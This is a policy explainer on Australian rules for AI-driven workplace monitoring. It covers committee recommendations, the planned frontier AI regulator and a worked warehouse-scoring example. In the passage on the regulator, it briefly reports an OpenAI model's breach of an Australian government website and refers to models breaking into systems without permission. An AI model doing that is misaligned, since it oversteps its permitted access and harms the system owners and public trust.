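The committee relied heavily on testimony, some of it second-hand. The Queensland Nurses and Midwives' Union said the Commonwealth Bank had used a desk booking system to judge which staff were productive, and had intimidated those with poor results into taking leave, but a nurses' union has no obvious first-hand knowledge of a bank. The evidence was stronger where witnesses described their own experience. Utsav Bhattarai, a gig driver, said he had reported a safety problem through the app and received an unrelated automated reply.

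The Finance Sector Union welcomed the committee's report. The union's national assistant secretary, Nicole McPherson, said in InnovationAus' *Committee calls for sweeping changes to workplace AI rules* that many of the recommendations matched what finance workers were asking for. But the recommendations were not binding, and by October 2026 HTI was still calling for a complaints channel like the one the committee had proposed.

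The committee wanted employment uses of AI to come under the "mandatory guardrails" that the federal industry department was drafting at the time. The government then moved away from compulsory rules, and as late as December 2025 it preferred voluntary guidance, according to the Centre for Future Work's *Five work-related commitments the PM should include in his mandatory AI standards*. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that AI standards would be mandatory.

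### The planned regulator for AI companies

The July announcement left room for rules on employers. In the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*, the government promised to introduce AI "without undercutting conditions". In August, Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) listed "improving AI safety in the workplace" among the government's priorities. The Centre for Future Work thought the standards could be significant if the government enforced obligations on those who implement AI as well as those who develop it.

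The plan that Albanese announced on 10 November is narrower. A new regulator would enforce safety and security standards for frontier AI companies, meaning those that develop the most advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies would have to:

- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
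- notify the government rapidly of incidents.

Those that failed to comply would face significant penalties. The immediate concern was security. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) described unease after a series of hacking incidents, including an OpenAI model's breach of an Australian government website. On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned after that breach.

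These duties would do little about workplace monitoring. Teramind sells monitoring software and Woolworths runs warehouses, and neither develops frontier models. Even if a monitoring product used a frontier model to summarise workers' emails, an evaluation would test what the model can do, not whether a particular manager should read the summaries. An incident report would cover a model that broke into a system without permission, but not an employer using the model as intended.

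A regulator of AI products could help limit hidden monitoring if parliament gave it a wider remit. It could, for example, require monitoring software to show an icon on the worker's screen whenever it is recording. Workers would then know about the monitoring without relying on the employer's honesty or a worker's complaint, but nothing in the November announcement suggests such a rule is planned.

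Unions nonetheless supported the plan. In *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) said it had campaigned for legislated protections since 2024. It also objected to the "harmful deployment" of AI by large companies to cut jobs and intensify work, and pointed to the 850 job cuts that Qantas announced the same day. A regulator confined to developers would not address that objection.

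The standards are not yet law. After the July speech, Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would draft the standards and that the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027. Parliament could still add duties for employers when it considers that legislation.

### The Joint Select Committee's final report

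The parliamentary committee on AI that heard Edward Santow in October published its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. It had heard that staff often experience AI as something management imposes on them. It recommended that the government encourage earlier and genuine consultation between employers and workers before AI tools go live, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

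The recommendation, as Dynamic Business reported it, covers AI tools generally, not monitoring specifically. It is also weaker than the House committee's, because the government would only encourage employers to consult workers, whereas employers could be penalised for ignoring a requirement. But its timing is better, because consultation before a tool goes live gives workers a chance to change the design, which modern awards do not guarantee.

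The committee also supported an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had already announced, and a permanent parliamentary committee to keep watch on AI. Under Recommendation 44, the government would work with unions and industry so that both businesses and workers gain from AI, especially in small and medium-sized firms.

In October, before the report, the committee sent the government a letter of early recommendations. One senator worried about interference after an allegation that the government had vetted the letter, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

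Business reactions were mostly friendly. Simon Crow of ADP, a payroll company, told Dynamic Business that employers should involve employees early and explain how AI may affect their roles. ADP's research found that only 13 per cent of Australian workers expected AI to have a positive effect on their job responsibilities in the coming year. Technology executives called the recommendations a solid start if they led to action, according to Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*. These companies sell software and services to employers and were responding to a recommendation that would cost employers very little, so they might react differently to a legal duty.

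### One scoring system under each approach

Suppose a company runs warehouses in Sydney and Melbourne, where its pickers have used handheld scanners for years. Without consulting anyone, the company switches on software that turns the scan times into a score out of 100 and offers extra shifts to the pickers with the highest scores. Only managers are shown the scores.

| | New South Wales safety Act | Victorian proposals | Planned federal AI regulator |
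|---|---|---|---|
| What the company would have to do | Assess and control the risks from the scores, the pace and the monitoring | Give 14 days' written notice and keep the scoring reasonable and proportionate | Nothing, unless it develops frontier AI |
| Who could act | SafeWork NSW, or a union official who suspects a breach | Depends on the bill | The new regulator, against AI developers only |
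| Would pickers learn about the scores? | Possibly, through consultation, an audit or a union inspection | Yes, if the company obeys the notice rule | No |
| Position in December 2026 | Passed; inspections must wait for guidelines | Proposals that need a bill | Announced; legislation expected in early 2027 |

In Sydney, the lack of consultation could be a breach even before the new duties start, because a score that decides who gets shifts may push people to work at an unsafe pace. A picker who notices they are no longer getting extra shifts could tell the health and safety representative, a colleague elected by the workers. A trained representative can issue a notice requiring the company to fix a suspected breach, and the company can ask an inspector to review the notice. SafeWork could then order the company to change the targets or add rest breaks, but it would not compensate the picker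 for the lost shifts.

The Melbourne pickers can use Victoria's existing safety law in much the same way, but the state has no equivalent of the New South Wales duty on software that allocates work. The proposed statute would help them most if it treated a new use of old data as new monitoring. Otherwise the company could say it introduced the scanners years ago and has nothing to announce. The human oversight rule might also apply if the loss of extra shifts counts as a significant effect.

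The federal regulator would have no role in either city. The House committee's recommendations would give the pickers a right to be consulted and a way to take a privacy dispute to the Fair Work Commission, while the Joint Select Committee's would let the company decline the government's encouragement. Under HTI's proposal, a picker could ask the Commission to examine the scoring itself, without having to show that it threatened anyone's health. But the picker would first have to find out that the score existed, and the only clue in this case is a roster with fewer shifts.
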